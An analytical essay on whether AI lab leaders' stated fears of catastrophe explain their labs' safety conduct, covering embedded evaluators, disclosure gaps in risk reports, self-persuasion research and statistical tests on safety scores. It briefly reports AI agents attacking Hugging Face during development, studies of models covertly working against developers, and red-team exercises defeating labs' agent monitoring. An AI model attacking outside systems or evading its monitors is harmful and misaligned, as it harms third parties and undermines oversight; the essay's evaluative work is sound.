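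Capability probably doesn't explain a difference that large among leading models. Leaders' stated beliefs don't explain it either, because Amodei, Altman, Musk and Hassabis have all warned that AI could be catastrophic. Most of the difference must come from something else, such as money, priorities, competence or, in Google's case, executives above Hassabis. Google DeepMind has a good reputation for safety research, but the result shows that a lab can publish dozens of papers on extreme risks and still sell a model with weaker safeguards than its rivals'.

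Artificial Analysis's index covers 56 models, but having more models doesn't solve the shortage of labs. Because Amodei runs Anthropic, testing ten of its models gives a more accurate picture of Anthropic but no more information about what other leaders would do.

Tests of released models also miss some of the conduct that matters most. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before release. The danger also depends on factors outside the model, such as whether the company monitors every use of it and how the company responds to a warning. Apollo's main example is the attack by OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The problem arose in development, well before the final version that outsiders usually test, so even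 an excellent test of that version could not have caught it.

### Evaluators inside the labs

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outsiders lasting, employee-like access, and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Altman then promised the same at OpenAI. In October, Anthropic announced that a team from METR had started. The team has six people, and *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors.

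METR's reviews of Anthropic's claims show what access can reveal. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR (2026) concluded in its original review that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this. METR explained that most of Anthropic's tests of how well the model could work alone had become too easy to be useful, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

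METR judged the next report, from August, more favorably. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's staff agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic's August report had a public and a private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how they differed. The public version described the gain in research speed from AI as large but less than a doubling. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below a factor of two, and it said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR, which had read both versions, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than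 two".

Anthropic's public report was somewhat more reassuring than the private one. The difference is small, and nothing Anthropic told the public was clearly false, but this is a rare direct observation of disclosure bias, and it comes from the lab with the best grades. Outsiders know about the difference only because METR could read both reports.

METR also made its own estimate of the speed-up. According to Bot Mutiny, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people spent 11 weeks at Anthropic on this work. They held about 15 interviews and took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the speed-up were 1.3 times or 3 times.

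Readers can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The evaluators say that they could freely share their broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers go faster. That is a reasonable motive for a company whose chief executive wants the whole field to slow down, though the same explanation would also suit a company that wanted to stay ahead.

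OpenAI's assessors have not yet published findings from the new arrangement, but some have published their terms. Apollo Research described its project in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Mowshowitz quotes the project's rules on publication in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, set out its conditions in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

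| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | How much AI speeds up research, and Anthropic's risk reports | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour |
| Length | 11 weeks for the first assessment | Four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
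| What the lab can keep out | Any non-public information | Confidential information, and anything learned only from staff that OpenAI won't confirm | Non-public information, and all results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| What the evaluator can still reveal | Whether Anthropic redacted anything and whether the findings depended on it | How redactions and refusals limit its conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI declined, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

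The last row matters most to a researcher because, under these terms, a reader at least learns that something is missing. Most company documents don't offer that. If a lab could remove evidence and also forbid the evaluator to mention it, a clean report would mean very little. OpenAI may not ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get Transluce's full findings. OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication.

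Transluce will study at least one internal model, but it can publish results only about models that OpenAI has released. This restriction is serious because the worst problems may appear before release, which was the reason for studying internal models.

METR's first project at OpenAI is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error. METR can set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, is there mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work than assessment.

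In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (NPR, 2026), several researchers said that Altman had promised much more. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Von Arx thinks employees help outsiders find their blind spots. If someone not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This rule might well deter an employee with a complaint about management from contacting Apollo.

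OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI had no legal obligation to give any of the assessors access, and it has let them see more than most outsiders ever have. But at least one of them does not meet the usual definition of an embedded evaluator.

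### Access by invitation

Labs decide whether to let evaluators in, so the labs that get evaluated are another selected sample. Anthropic and OpenAI, which let evaluators in during the autumn of 2026, already had the two highest scores on the AI Safety Index. A lab that expects an embarrassing report has good reason to refuse, and nobody can tell from Anthropic's results what evaluators would find at DeepSeek.

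After choosing an outside reviewer, a lab can still control who does the work and how much access they get. OpenAI reviews Transluce's staff before they start and decides on each request for more access. It had also worked with Apollo and METR before. A lab is more likely to invite back a group whose questions it can tolerate, and every group that hopes to return knows this. This doesn't mean that OpenAI chose Apollo and METR for being lenient, and METR's reviews of Anthropic suggest that it didn't.

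Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR can't act as a check on Anthropic at all. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with such connections would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also argues that METR has too few people for the job and that any authority it has at Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic allows, whereas a bank supervisor has the government's backing and can't be asked to leave.

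The last point is the strongest. The others are harder to judge, since almost everyone with the expertise to assess these models knows people who build them. METR is also less short of money than it was. It reported in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it doesn't need the labs' fees. Gyges asks whether METR could stop Anthropic from doing something dangerous, but a researcher studying leaders' beliefs only needs METR to describe accurately what Anthropic does, which an evaluator with no authority could still do.

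Inside access can also make a careful lab look worse. Suppose one lab has ten serious weaknesses and lets in evaluators, who find and publish five. Another lab has thirty and lets in nobody. Anyone counting known weaknesses would rate the second lab safer. Selection can therefore distort the comparison in either direction, because labs with less to hide may be more willing to grant access, but granting it produces bad news that other labs avoid.

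Letting evaluators in could itself be evidence that leaders' beliefs matter. Amodei's commitment fits that explanation because he made it voluntarily, in an essay about the dangers of moving too fast. Altman's motive is less clear because his promise followed both Anthropic's commitment and the Hugging Face attack, which had embarrassed OpenAI. Fear of catastrophe, competition with Anthropic and the need to repair OpenAI's reputation could each explain it.

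METR has come closest to testing two labs in the same way from the inside. In March 2026 it published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its staff tried to defeat part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents. In October it reported on a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, in which a tester from Redwood Research also took part. The testers found new vulnerabilities at both companies. The number found at each is not a sound basis for ranking the two labs, because OpenAI faced two testers instead of one and the work happened seven months later.

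Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that repeatable tests and expert evaluators matter as well as access. If the same people ran the same exercise for the same length of time at every lab, the results would measure conduct better than any existing scorecard. To test whether leaders' beliefs explain that conduct, the exercise would have to include labs whose leaders are not worried about AI risk. Mistral would be the obvious place to start, but it would have to agree to take part or a government would have to require it.

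## What leaders believe, and whether their position shaped it

A researcher would still have to find out what the leaders believe, even with perfect measurements of conduct at all nine labs. The only evidence is what leaders say, sign, write and do, and most of it comes from people running companies worth billions. A leader may not mean what they say, or may sincerely hold a view only because years of running an AI company have made it comfortable. The second possibility is harder to deal with because even leaked emails would not reveal it.

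### Evidence that is hard to fake

A public warning is good evidence of worry only if an unworried leader would be unlikely to give one. Suppose an outsider thinks a chief executive is as likely to be worried as not, so the odds are 1 to 1. Suppose also that 60% of worried chief executives warn the public about extinction, and that 40% of unworried ones do too, because warnings get attention. After hearing a warning, the outsider should multiply the odds by 60/40, which makes them 1.5 to 1. The probability that this leader is worried rises only from 50% to 60%.

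Now suppose the leader does something expensive that 30% of worried leaders would do, but only 3% of unworried ones. The odds that the leader is worried become 10 to 1, and the probability rises to 91%. If the leader doesn't do it, the odds become 70 to 97, and the probability falls only to 42%. The percentages are invented, but they show why a rare, expensive act can be strong evidence of worry while its absence is only weak evidence against it.

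Public statements are the easiest evidence to fake. An interview reaches investors, recruits, customers and lawmakers at once, and a chief executive can change the emphasis from one occasion to the next. In April 2023 Sundar Pichai told CBS's *60 Minutes* that the downside of AI was humanity losing control of it at some point. In 2025 he said the biggest risk could be missing out. He may have meant both, but a researcher who found only one of these remarks would have misjudged him.

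Signed letters are a little better as evidence because everyone signs the same words. But the 2023 statement on extinction was a single sentence that committed nobody to anything, so leaders could sign it without giving anything up. A signature also shows the signatory's view, not the company's. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, signed the statement, and the next month his boss, Satya Nadella, told *Wired* that he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of human-level AI. Signing the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence was a bigger step, since a lab leader who signed it was asking governments to ban something the lab might want to build. But the ban would have done the least harm to companies that expected to lose the race, and Z.ai, whose chief executive signed, was behind its American rivals.

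Remarks a leader made before taking the job are harder to dismiss, because the job can't have shaped them, although the hope of getting it might have. Private messages are useful because the writer usually didn't expect the public to read them. The best example is the emails released through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

Even private messages are written for an audience, however, as Altman's pitch to Musk was. The two sides in the lawsuit also had reason to publish whatever helped their case. And the people who received Altman's emails could not always tell what drove him. In September 2017 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, asked him in an email, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most tasks.) If Sutskever couldn't tell after working with Altman for nearly two years, outsiders should be cautious about inferring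 his motives from a few exhibits.

It is harder to doubt that people hold a belief when they risk their own money on it. Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) used this idea in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* to study financiers who traded in securities made from American mortgages. After house prices crashed in 2007–2009, many people assumed that these financiers had seen the crash coming and carried on regardless. Asking the financiers would have been useless, so the researchers looked at what they had done with their own homes. They took 400 mid-level managers from the attendance list of a 2006 industry conference and used public records to trace the homes these managers bought and sold from 2000 to 2010. For comparison, they did the same for 400 stock analysts who did not cover housebuilders and 400 lawyers who did not specialise in property.

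Managers who expected a crash should have sold homes between 2004 and 2006, or at least avoided buying second homes or trading up to more expensive ones. Instead of selling, they bought more housing, and their homes performed significantly worse as investments than those of the analysts and lawyers. The simplest explanation is that most of them believed in the boom. Cheng and colleagues could not see everyone's complete finances, so they may have missed some managers who bet against housing in other ways. The managers were also unlikely to hold subprime mortgages, so we can't infer from their homes what they thought of the riskiest loans.

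This method doesn't transfer neatly to AI. A financier who expected a housing crash could sell their house and rent, but a chief executive who expects extinction can't reduce their exposure by selling anything, and no investment pays out afterwards. A leader who stopped saving for old age might expect extinction, or might expect AI to make everyone so rich that saving is pointless. Leaders' trades in their own company's shares would be a poor substitute, because loyalty can affect what people do with those shares. Cheng and colleagues preferred to study homes for that reason.

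Professional sacrifices are the nearest equivalent. Both leaders of OpenAI's team on controlling very capable AI resigned in 2024, but famous researchers can easily find new jobs, and neither of them ran the company. Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model is closer to the evidence a researcher needs, because Amodei runs Anthropic and the company loses time against its rivals by delaying.

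### Four routes from the job to the belief

Suppose a lab's chief executive used to warn about extinction, and the lab's chief executive now calls the idea overblown. There are four ways this could have come about:

- Strategic speech. The leader is as worried as ever but is trying to stop a safety law. The stated belief is false, and a researcher who records it has measured the wrong thing.
- Self-persuasion. The leader has spent two years arguing against the law and now believes the arguments. The belief is real and may affect the lab's conduct, but the job produced it.
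- Selection. The worried leader left, and the board hired somebody who had always been relaxed. The new leader's belief is real and older than the job, but whatever made the board want a relaxed leader may also have made the lab less careful.
- Learning. The lab's models have turned out to be easier to control than the leader expected. The belief follows the evidence, but the same evidence might lead any sensible leader to take fewer precautions.

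All four could also make a calm leader sound frightened. If a lab's model misbehaves badly in a test, the chief executive may become more worried and the safeguards stricter, even if the engineers would have tightened them without being told to. Learning can therefore produce a link between belief and conduct that does not depend on who is in charge. A researcher who ruled out lying would still have to consider the other three routes.

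### Beliefs that followed a coin toss

Psychologists and economists have demonstrated self-persuasion by randomly assigning people a side to argue. Since people's existing beliefs can't have determined their side, a later difference in belief between the sides must come from the assignment.

Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, had graduate students bargain over a lawsuit in which a motorcyclist demanded $100,000 from a driver. Autor's lecture notes, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006), describe the procedure. Both students in a pair read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real case in Texas. Each wrote down what they considered a fair settlement and guessed what a judge had awarded, with a $1 bonus for a guess within $5,000 of the actual award of $30,560. They then had half an hour to settle, and every five minutes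 without a deal cost both students legal fees.

The two groups differed only in when students learned which side they were on. Some learned before they read the testimony, and others only after they had read it and written down their estimates. In the first group, 72% of pairs settled, compared with 94% in the second. Everyone had a side by the time the bargaining started, so a desire to win can't explain the difference. It arose because the first group already had a side to favor while reading the evidence.

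The effect on beliefs was large. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) lists the experiment, which had a sample of 94, in a review of earlier work. Knowing one's side before reading widened the gap between plaintiffs' and defendants' guesses about the judge's award by about $25,500, and the gap between their ideas of a fair settlement by about $26,000. Each effect is roughly one standard deviation, a measure of how much answers typically vary.

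These figures are probably too high. In *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the experiment on computers and found that knowing one's side early again made settlement less likely, but by much less than in the original. They judged the replication a success, although their own Bayesian analysis of the old and new results together favored no effect.

Schwardmann and colleagues provide better evidence because they studied people who argue seriously and often. They surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions, two held in person in 2019 and two online in 2020 and 2021. The organisers announced a motion, such as one regretting the European Union's freedom of movement, and assigned each team a side at random. The debaters had 15 minutes to prepare, and just before they spoke, the researchers asked them how likely it was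 that factual statements relevant to the motion were true, and paid them for accuracy.

At the start of each competition, debaters who would later support a motion and those who would oppose it held the same beliefs about the facts. After 15 minutes of preparation, their beliefs were about 7 percentage points apart, with each side thinking the facts that helped it were more likely to be true. Their predictions of which side would win most of the debates on the same motion in other rooms, where their own skill made no difference, were also about 6 points apart. Each gap is about a quarter of a standard deviation, far smaller than in the lawsuit experiment. The gaps across the debates were about a fifth of the average effect in the laboratory studies the researchers reviewed.

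Listening to the other side for an hour did little to bring the two sides' beliefs closer. The gap on facts narrowed to about 5 points, but the gap on who would win widened to about 8. Raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 also made no clear difference. Experienced debaters were less biased than novices about facts, but just as biased about the strength of their side. The side people argued affected their donations less than their beliefs. Before the debate, the two sides did not differ significantly in how much they gave to charities linked to the motion, although online debaters may have rushed that question.

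A chief executive defends a position for years instead of an hour. *A Behavioral Approach to Law and Economics* (Jolls, Sunstein and Thaler, 1998) describes a survey of presidents of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, whose roles are comparably lasting. Researchers asked both groups which other districts were comparable to their own for setting pay. The districts that union presidents listed paid an average of $27,633, compared with $26,922 for those that board presidents listed. Only the researchers would see the answers, so nobody had much to gain by exaggerating. The difference was about 2.4% of a teacher's salary, while the two sides' last offers before a strike were typically only about 1% apart.

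But people who already think teachers are badly paid are more likely to become union presidents, and Autor's notes list omitted causes among the survey's limitations. The survey therefore can't separate self-persuasion from selection, though it does cover people in lasting roles. The debates isolate self-persuasion but last only an hour. Neither shows how far years of running an AI lab would move someone's beliefs. A seven-point shift is small compared with the gap between Amodei's 25% and the view that extinction is a fantasy, but nobody knows whether such shifts add up over time.

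The experiments predict only that leaders will come to believe what they have to argue, and lab leaders have to argue different things to different people. A founder who recruits researchers by saying that AI is dangerous and that the lab will handle it well has a motive to believe in the danger. When the same founder asks a legislature to leave the company alone, the motive is to believe the danger is under control. A sceptic such as Mensch, who tells governments that fears of extinction are overblown, also has a motive to believe what he argues. At the online debates, Schwardmann and colleagues also questioned the adjudicators, who knew the motions but had no side. Their average belief fell between those of the two teams, which suggests that both teams had moved. The beliefs of sceptical leaders therefore need explaining as much as those of worried ones.

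### A decade of statements

Altman has changed his tone more than the other leaders, and his statements go back to before OpenAI existed.

| Date | What Altman said or did | His situation |
|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | Wrote that superhuman AI was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" | Ran a start-up investor, Y Combinator |
| June 2015 | Said AI would most likely end the world, "but in the meantime, there'll be great companies" | Was helping to set up OpenAI |
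| May 2023 | Signed the statement on extinction | ChatGPT was six months old |
| November 2023 | Said "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct" | Was about to be briefly removed by his board |
| September 2024 | Published an essay, *The Intelligence Age*, in which the only downside he specified was disruption to jobs | OpenAI had opposed California's safety bill, SB 1047 |
| Late 2024 | Told Fox News that society already knows how to handle things more capable than any one person | The governor had vetoed the bill |
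| September 2026 | Backed Amodei's call for a slowdown | OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face |

Selection can't explain these changes, since Altman was the same person throughout, but the other three routes can. He may have played down the danger because OpenAI was fighting regulation. After years of reassuring investors and officials, he may have come to believe his own reassurances. Or he may have noticed that ChatGPT mostly did what people asked and concluded that AI was easier to control than he had feared. That inference would be weak, because a chatbot's obedience is little evidence of how machines much cleverer than people would behave, but he could have made it sincerely.

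Amodei's emphasis has also shifted. In 2023 *The New York Times* called Anthropic the "White-Hot Center of A.I. Doomerism". In October 2024 he published *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay of about 14,000 words on how good life could become if AI goes well, partly in response to his reputation as a doomer. By September 2026 he was calling for a slowdown. Anthropic kept growing throughout, so its growth alone can't explain why he first sounded more cheerful and then more alarmed.

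But Amodei may not have changed his mind about the danger in 2024. A person can think that catastrophe has a one in four chance and still write a long essay about how things could go well. Researchers who scored the mood of his writing would find a big change, but they might find none if they recorded only his stated probabilities. The same applies to Altman, although "I don't think we're all going to go extinct" is a claim and not just a mood. Someone could say that and still believe there is a 10% chance of extinction, which most people would find terrifying.

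Zuckerberg's record is more consistent. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, he invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to stop talking about the dangers of AI. In 2016 an interviewer asked whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, and he answered "more hysterical". He later made a narrower claim, that nothing he or others would work on in the next year came close to posing an existential risk. This leaves open whether later work could pose one.

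Zuckerberg's consistency doesn't prove that he was sincere, because he was running a large company with an interest in AI for the whole decade. Metz writes that Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world by moving into AI. If so, his stated view matched his company's interests from the beginning, and there is no earlier period when his interests were different to use as a comparison.

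Mensch's dismissive remarks come from his time at Mistral. Neither his stated belief nor his position has changed enough to tell whether one follows the other.

### Is extinction a sales pitch?

Some critics think the worried leaders are the ones to distrust. They argue that an executive who says a product could end the world is also saying it is extraordinarily powerful, which impresses customers and investors. Talk of a future catastrophe can also distract lawmakers from the harm AI is already doing, or delay regulation indefinitely. It can also encourage rules that only large companies can afford to follow, as Mensch alleges. Critics on the left popularized this argument, and the Republicans Ted Cruz and JD Vance have since made versions of it.

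One reply, made in late 2024, is that most technology chiefs don't talk this way. Of those running technology giants at the time, only Musk explicitly called AI an existential risk. Nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms, and if fear of extinction were good for the industry, their leaders should have been spreading it. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, had called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped". Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips used to train large models, had compared AI to a microwave oven. When asked about extinction on television, Apple's Tim Cook called for regulation and avoided the question.

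This reply is good evidence against an industry-wide plot, but it is a weaker defence of the labs' founders, because a start-up and an established company have different things to sell. Apple can sell phones without persuading anyone that superintelligence is coming. In 2015 OpenAI had no product, but it could offer donors and researchers a chance to stop Google from controlling a dangerous technology. So Cook's silence is little evidence of whether fear was useful to Altman. Across the industry, founders of specialised labs worry and heads of established companies don't, which is also what we would expect if position shaped stated belief.

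The companies' lobbying gives the reply more support. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, which would have imposed safety duties on developers of the most powerful models. Companies that wanted fear to lead to regulation would have had reason to welcome the bill. Google and OpenAI both had leaders who had signed the extinction statement, so their opposition does not fit well with the claim that leaders voice fear to bring about tough rules. A defender of the marketing argument could still say that the companies wanted different regulation, or only the publicity.

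The rejoinder is that Altman in particular warned of extinction when OpenAI needed money and talented people who cared about safety, then became more cheerful once it had a popular product and the main threat was regulation. This argument doesn't require most worried leaders to be insincere. Insiders have said in private that the founders' concern is usually genuine, but that allows for exceptions, and insiders have their own reasons to think well of their employers.

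Altman's record fits the rejoinder, but not perfectly. He published his bleakest sentence in February 2015, before he pitched an AI lab to Musk, and he signed the extinction statement in 2023, when ChatGPT was already a hit. In 2015 he may already have been planning the lab, and in 2023 he may have hoped to influence the first AI laws. But motives are easy to find after the fact. A fairer test would be to ask people who know the industry, but haven't seen Altman's statements, which tone would have served OpenAI best in each year, and then compare their answers with what he said.

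The argument resumed in September 2026, after Amodei called for a slowdown and Altman, Hassabis and Musk backed him. In the Associated Press article *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, Burke asked what the companies stood to gain and noted in the headline that they were seeking to shape how AI is controlled. One possible gain was political, since midterm elections were close and companies that propose rules early may get to influence those rules. Another was competitive, because Anthropic and OpenAI were ahead and would stay ahead if every lab slowed down equally.

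They also risked hurting their own companies. A slowdown delays products, and a chief executive who says that the company's own systems could endanger humanity helps anyone who wants to sue it or regulate it more strictly. Investors might conclude that the technology is powerful, or that the government may soon restrict it. The competitive explanation fits Musk less well, because xAI was behind, though he might have hoped that a slowdown would help it catch up. But if a slowdown helps leading labs stay ahead and also helps trailing labs catch up, self-interest would predict support from everyone, so it can't explain why some people support a slowdown and others don't.

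Amodei's own explanation is that the evidence changed. Outsiders can confirm that the attack by AI agents he cited happened, but they can't easily tell how much it influenced him, because Anthropic's position had also changed. It was trying to catch up with OpenAI in 2023 and was one of the leaders by 2026. Either new evidence or Anthropic's stronger position could have made a slowdown more attractive to him by 2026.

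### Telling the routes apart

A belief that someone recorded before taking a job can't be a product of that job. Amodei passes this test best of the four leaders, since he was working on AI risk years before he had Anthropic to promote. Running Anthropic may have strengthened or weakened his worry but did not create it. The test doesn't rule out selection, however, and Amodei's early record makes selection more likely, because he helped found a lab that suited what he already believed.

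Altman passes this test less clearly. His blog post came three months before his email to Musk and ten months before OpenAI launched, so it is decent evidence that he was worried, but he could already have been thinking about a lab. Zuckerberg had been running Facebook for a decade when he met Musk, so the test can't be applied to him. To test Mensch, a researcher would need to find something he wrote or told colleagues about extreme risks before he co-founded Mistral in 2023. Studies of other kinds of firms have recorded the views of many more leaders from before they took office.

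Another test is whether a leader's beliefs change when their position does. A change alone proves little, because outside events could also have caused it, so a researcher needs to compare the leader with someone who saw the same events but whose interests did not change. In 2023, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who did not go to work for a big technology company, became one of the best-known people warning of extinction from AI. Altman began to sound more relaxed late that year. If the public evidence had been reassuring, Bengio should have relaxed too. This counts against the explanation that Altman changed because of what he learned, but it doesn't settle the question, because it compares only two people and Altman could see unreleased models that Bengio could not. Alexandr Wang warned about bioweapons before he joined Meta, so his statements before and after the move can also be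 compared.

Neither of these tests can distinguish a leader who is pretending from one who has been persuaded by their own arguments. An experiment with the same motorcycle lawsuit suggests how a researcher might do it. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) asked some of 98 business students to list the weaknesses in their own case before bargaining. Plaintiffs' and defendants' guesses about the judge's award differed by an average of $21,783 in pairs who did not make a list and $4,676 in pairs who did. The share of pairs who failed to settle fell from 35% to 4%. In earlier work, telling people about the bias had not helped. They expected the other side to be biased, but not themselves.

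An interviewer could ask Altman or Mensch, in confidence, to spend an hour writing the best case against his own view and then give a probability of catastrophe. If it differed much from his earlier estimate, self-persuasion would be the likelier explanation for his view. A leader who had been pretending would have no new reason to change his answer, and one who had already weighed the evidence carefully would find little new to consider. The students had held their positions for less than an hour, so a small change in a chief executive's estimate would be hard to interpret. No leader has publicly agreed to anything like this.

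Researchers could also ask leaders to bet. In the debating study, a participant who gave a statement a probability of *r* per cent won a prize with probability 1 − (*R* − *r*/100)², where *R* is 1 if the statement was true and 0 if it was false. A debater who was 70% sure did best by answering 70, which gave an expected 79% chance of the prize, while answering 100 gave 70%. Nobody could collect on a bet about extinction, but leaders could bet on nearer events, such as whether any lab will report within a year that a model evaded its monitoring. A €50 prize would not motivate a billionaire, but the prospect of a published record of bad forecasts might.

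Until leaders agree to such tests, outsiders can look for statements that hurt the speaker's own interests. Hassabis's warnings are somewhat more credible because they are awkward for Google, which has worked against some safety legislation. Amodei's call for a slowdown became more credible when Anthropic delayed training its own model. It would be more credible still if Anthropic accepted a delay that let a rival overtake it. Altman's support for the slowdown is harder to interpret, because staying silent after the Hugging Face attack would have hurt him too.

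For the sceptics, speaking against their companies' interests would mean admitting danger. Mensch could support a law that required Mistral to pay for catastrophic-risk testing, or Zuckerberg could say that fear of an AI takeover was reasonable. Their dismissals of the danger have suited their companies, so they are weak evidence of what either man thinks, even if both are sincere. A researcher comparing worried leaders with unworried ones therefore has a reasonable case for counting Amodei as worried, but much less evidence for counting Zuckerberg and Mensch as unworried.

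## What a comparison of nine companies can show

A researcher could take leaders at their word and group the nine companies by whether their leaders have said they fear catastrophe. Amodei, Altman and Hassabis have, so their companies are "concerned" and the other six are "unconcerned". On the Summer 2026 AI Safety Index, the concerned companies average about 2.3 and the unconcerned ones about 0.75. With so few companies, a gap that large could arise by chance, and a permutation test shows how often it would.

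### Shuffling the labels

The researcher writes each company's score on a card and puts a sticker on the three cards that belong to concerned leaders. If beliefs had no connection with scores, any three cards would be equally likely to have the stickers. There are (9 × 8 × 7)/(3 × 2 × 1) = 84 ways to choose three cards from nine. The researcher calculates the gap between the chosen three and the other six for all 84 choices, then counts how many gaps are at least as large as the real one. The p-value is that count divided by 84, and researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

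Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the three highest scores, so none of the other 83 ways to choose three of the nine companies gives as large a gap. The p-value is therefore 1/84, or 0.012.

But this grouping leaves out Musk, who has warned of extinction for over a decade. Adding his company, xAI, brings the concerned group to four, and there are 126 ways to choose four companies from nine. Four of those choices produce a gap between the groups at least as large as the real one: the top three companies plus Meta, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or xAI itself. Z.ai arguably belongs in the concerned group too, because its chief executive signed the call to prohibit superintelligence. There are also 126 ways to choose five companies, and seven of those choices produce a gap at least as large as the real one.

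| Counted as concerned | Compared with | Gap in average score | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | The other six | 1.56 | 1/84 = 0.012 |
| The same three and xAI | The other five | 1.13 | 4/126 = 0.032 |
| The same three, xAI and Z.ai | The other four | 0.95 | 7/126 = 0.056 |
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI | Meta, the only other US company | 0.58 | 2/5 = 0.4 |

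The last row covers only the five American companies, counting Google DeepMind as American because Google owns it. Meta is the only unconcerned company among them. If each of the five is treated in turn as the unconcerned one, two of them, Meta and xAI, give a gap at least as large as the one observed. This test could not have given a significant result, because the p-value would have been one in five even if Meta had scored zero.

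These p-values are one-sided, so they count only gaps in the direction the claim predicts. That is reasonable if the researcher chose the direction before looking at the data. A researcher who would have been just as interested to find worried leaders running worse labs should count large gaps in both directions, which raises the p-value in the second row from 4/126 to 7/126.

The Index also gives marks for voicing fear, but those marks don't produce these results. Without the Information Sharing domain, the p-values in the first two rows stay the same, and the third is either 7/126 or 8/126.

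### Sixteen ways to sort nine companies

The researcher has to make at least four debatable choices: whether Hassabis or Pichai speaks for Google, whether Wang or Zuckerberg speaks for Meta, whether to count xAI as concerned, and whether to count Z.ai as concerned. These four choices allow 16 ways to sort the companies, even if Anthropic and OpenAI are fixed as concerned and Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral as not concerned.

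Running the test on all 16 gives p-values from 0.008 to 0.143, ten of them below 0.05. The lowest comes from using Hassabis and Wang to represent their companies and leaving out xAI. The highest comes from using Pichai and Zuckerberg instead and counting both xAI and Z.ai as concerned. A researcher could try a few versions, publish the one with the lowest p-value, and still honestly describe each choice as sensible.

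Leaving xAI out is the hardest choice to defend. Musk plainly voices fear, and excluding him for the obvious reason, that his company doesn't act on it, would mean using conduct to decide who counts as worried. The test would then find that worried leaders run careful labs because the researcher had removed the exception. Of the eight versions that include xAI, only three have p-values below 0.05, and all three depend on using Hassabis's beliefs to represent Google's leadership.

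A researcher could also require better evidence than public statements and count only Amodei as worried. His company, Anthropic, has the top score, but a company picked at random from the nine would have the top score one time in nine. The p-value is therefore 0.11, the lowest possible when only one company counts as having a worried leader.

The best protection is to have several people who haven't seen the scores read the leaders' statements and sort the companies by a written rule. Such people would be harder to find now, since anyone who follows AI closely knows roughly how these labs rank.

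### Other labels that fit as well

The p-value of 0.012 means that the scores and the labels would rarely correlate this strongly by chance. Even a p-value this low doesn't show that fear causes careful conduct, because other labels also correlate with the scores.

xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all started in 2023, and they have the three lowest scores. A test of whether new labs score worse therefore gives 1/84, exactly the same as the best result for belief. American companies average 1.78 and the others 0.64, which gives 3/126, or 0.024. Money follows a similar pattern, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google earn far more from AI than Mistral or Z.ai does.

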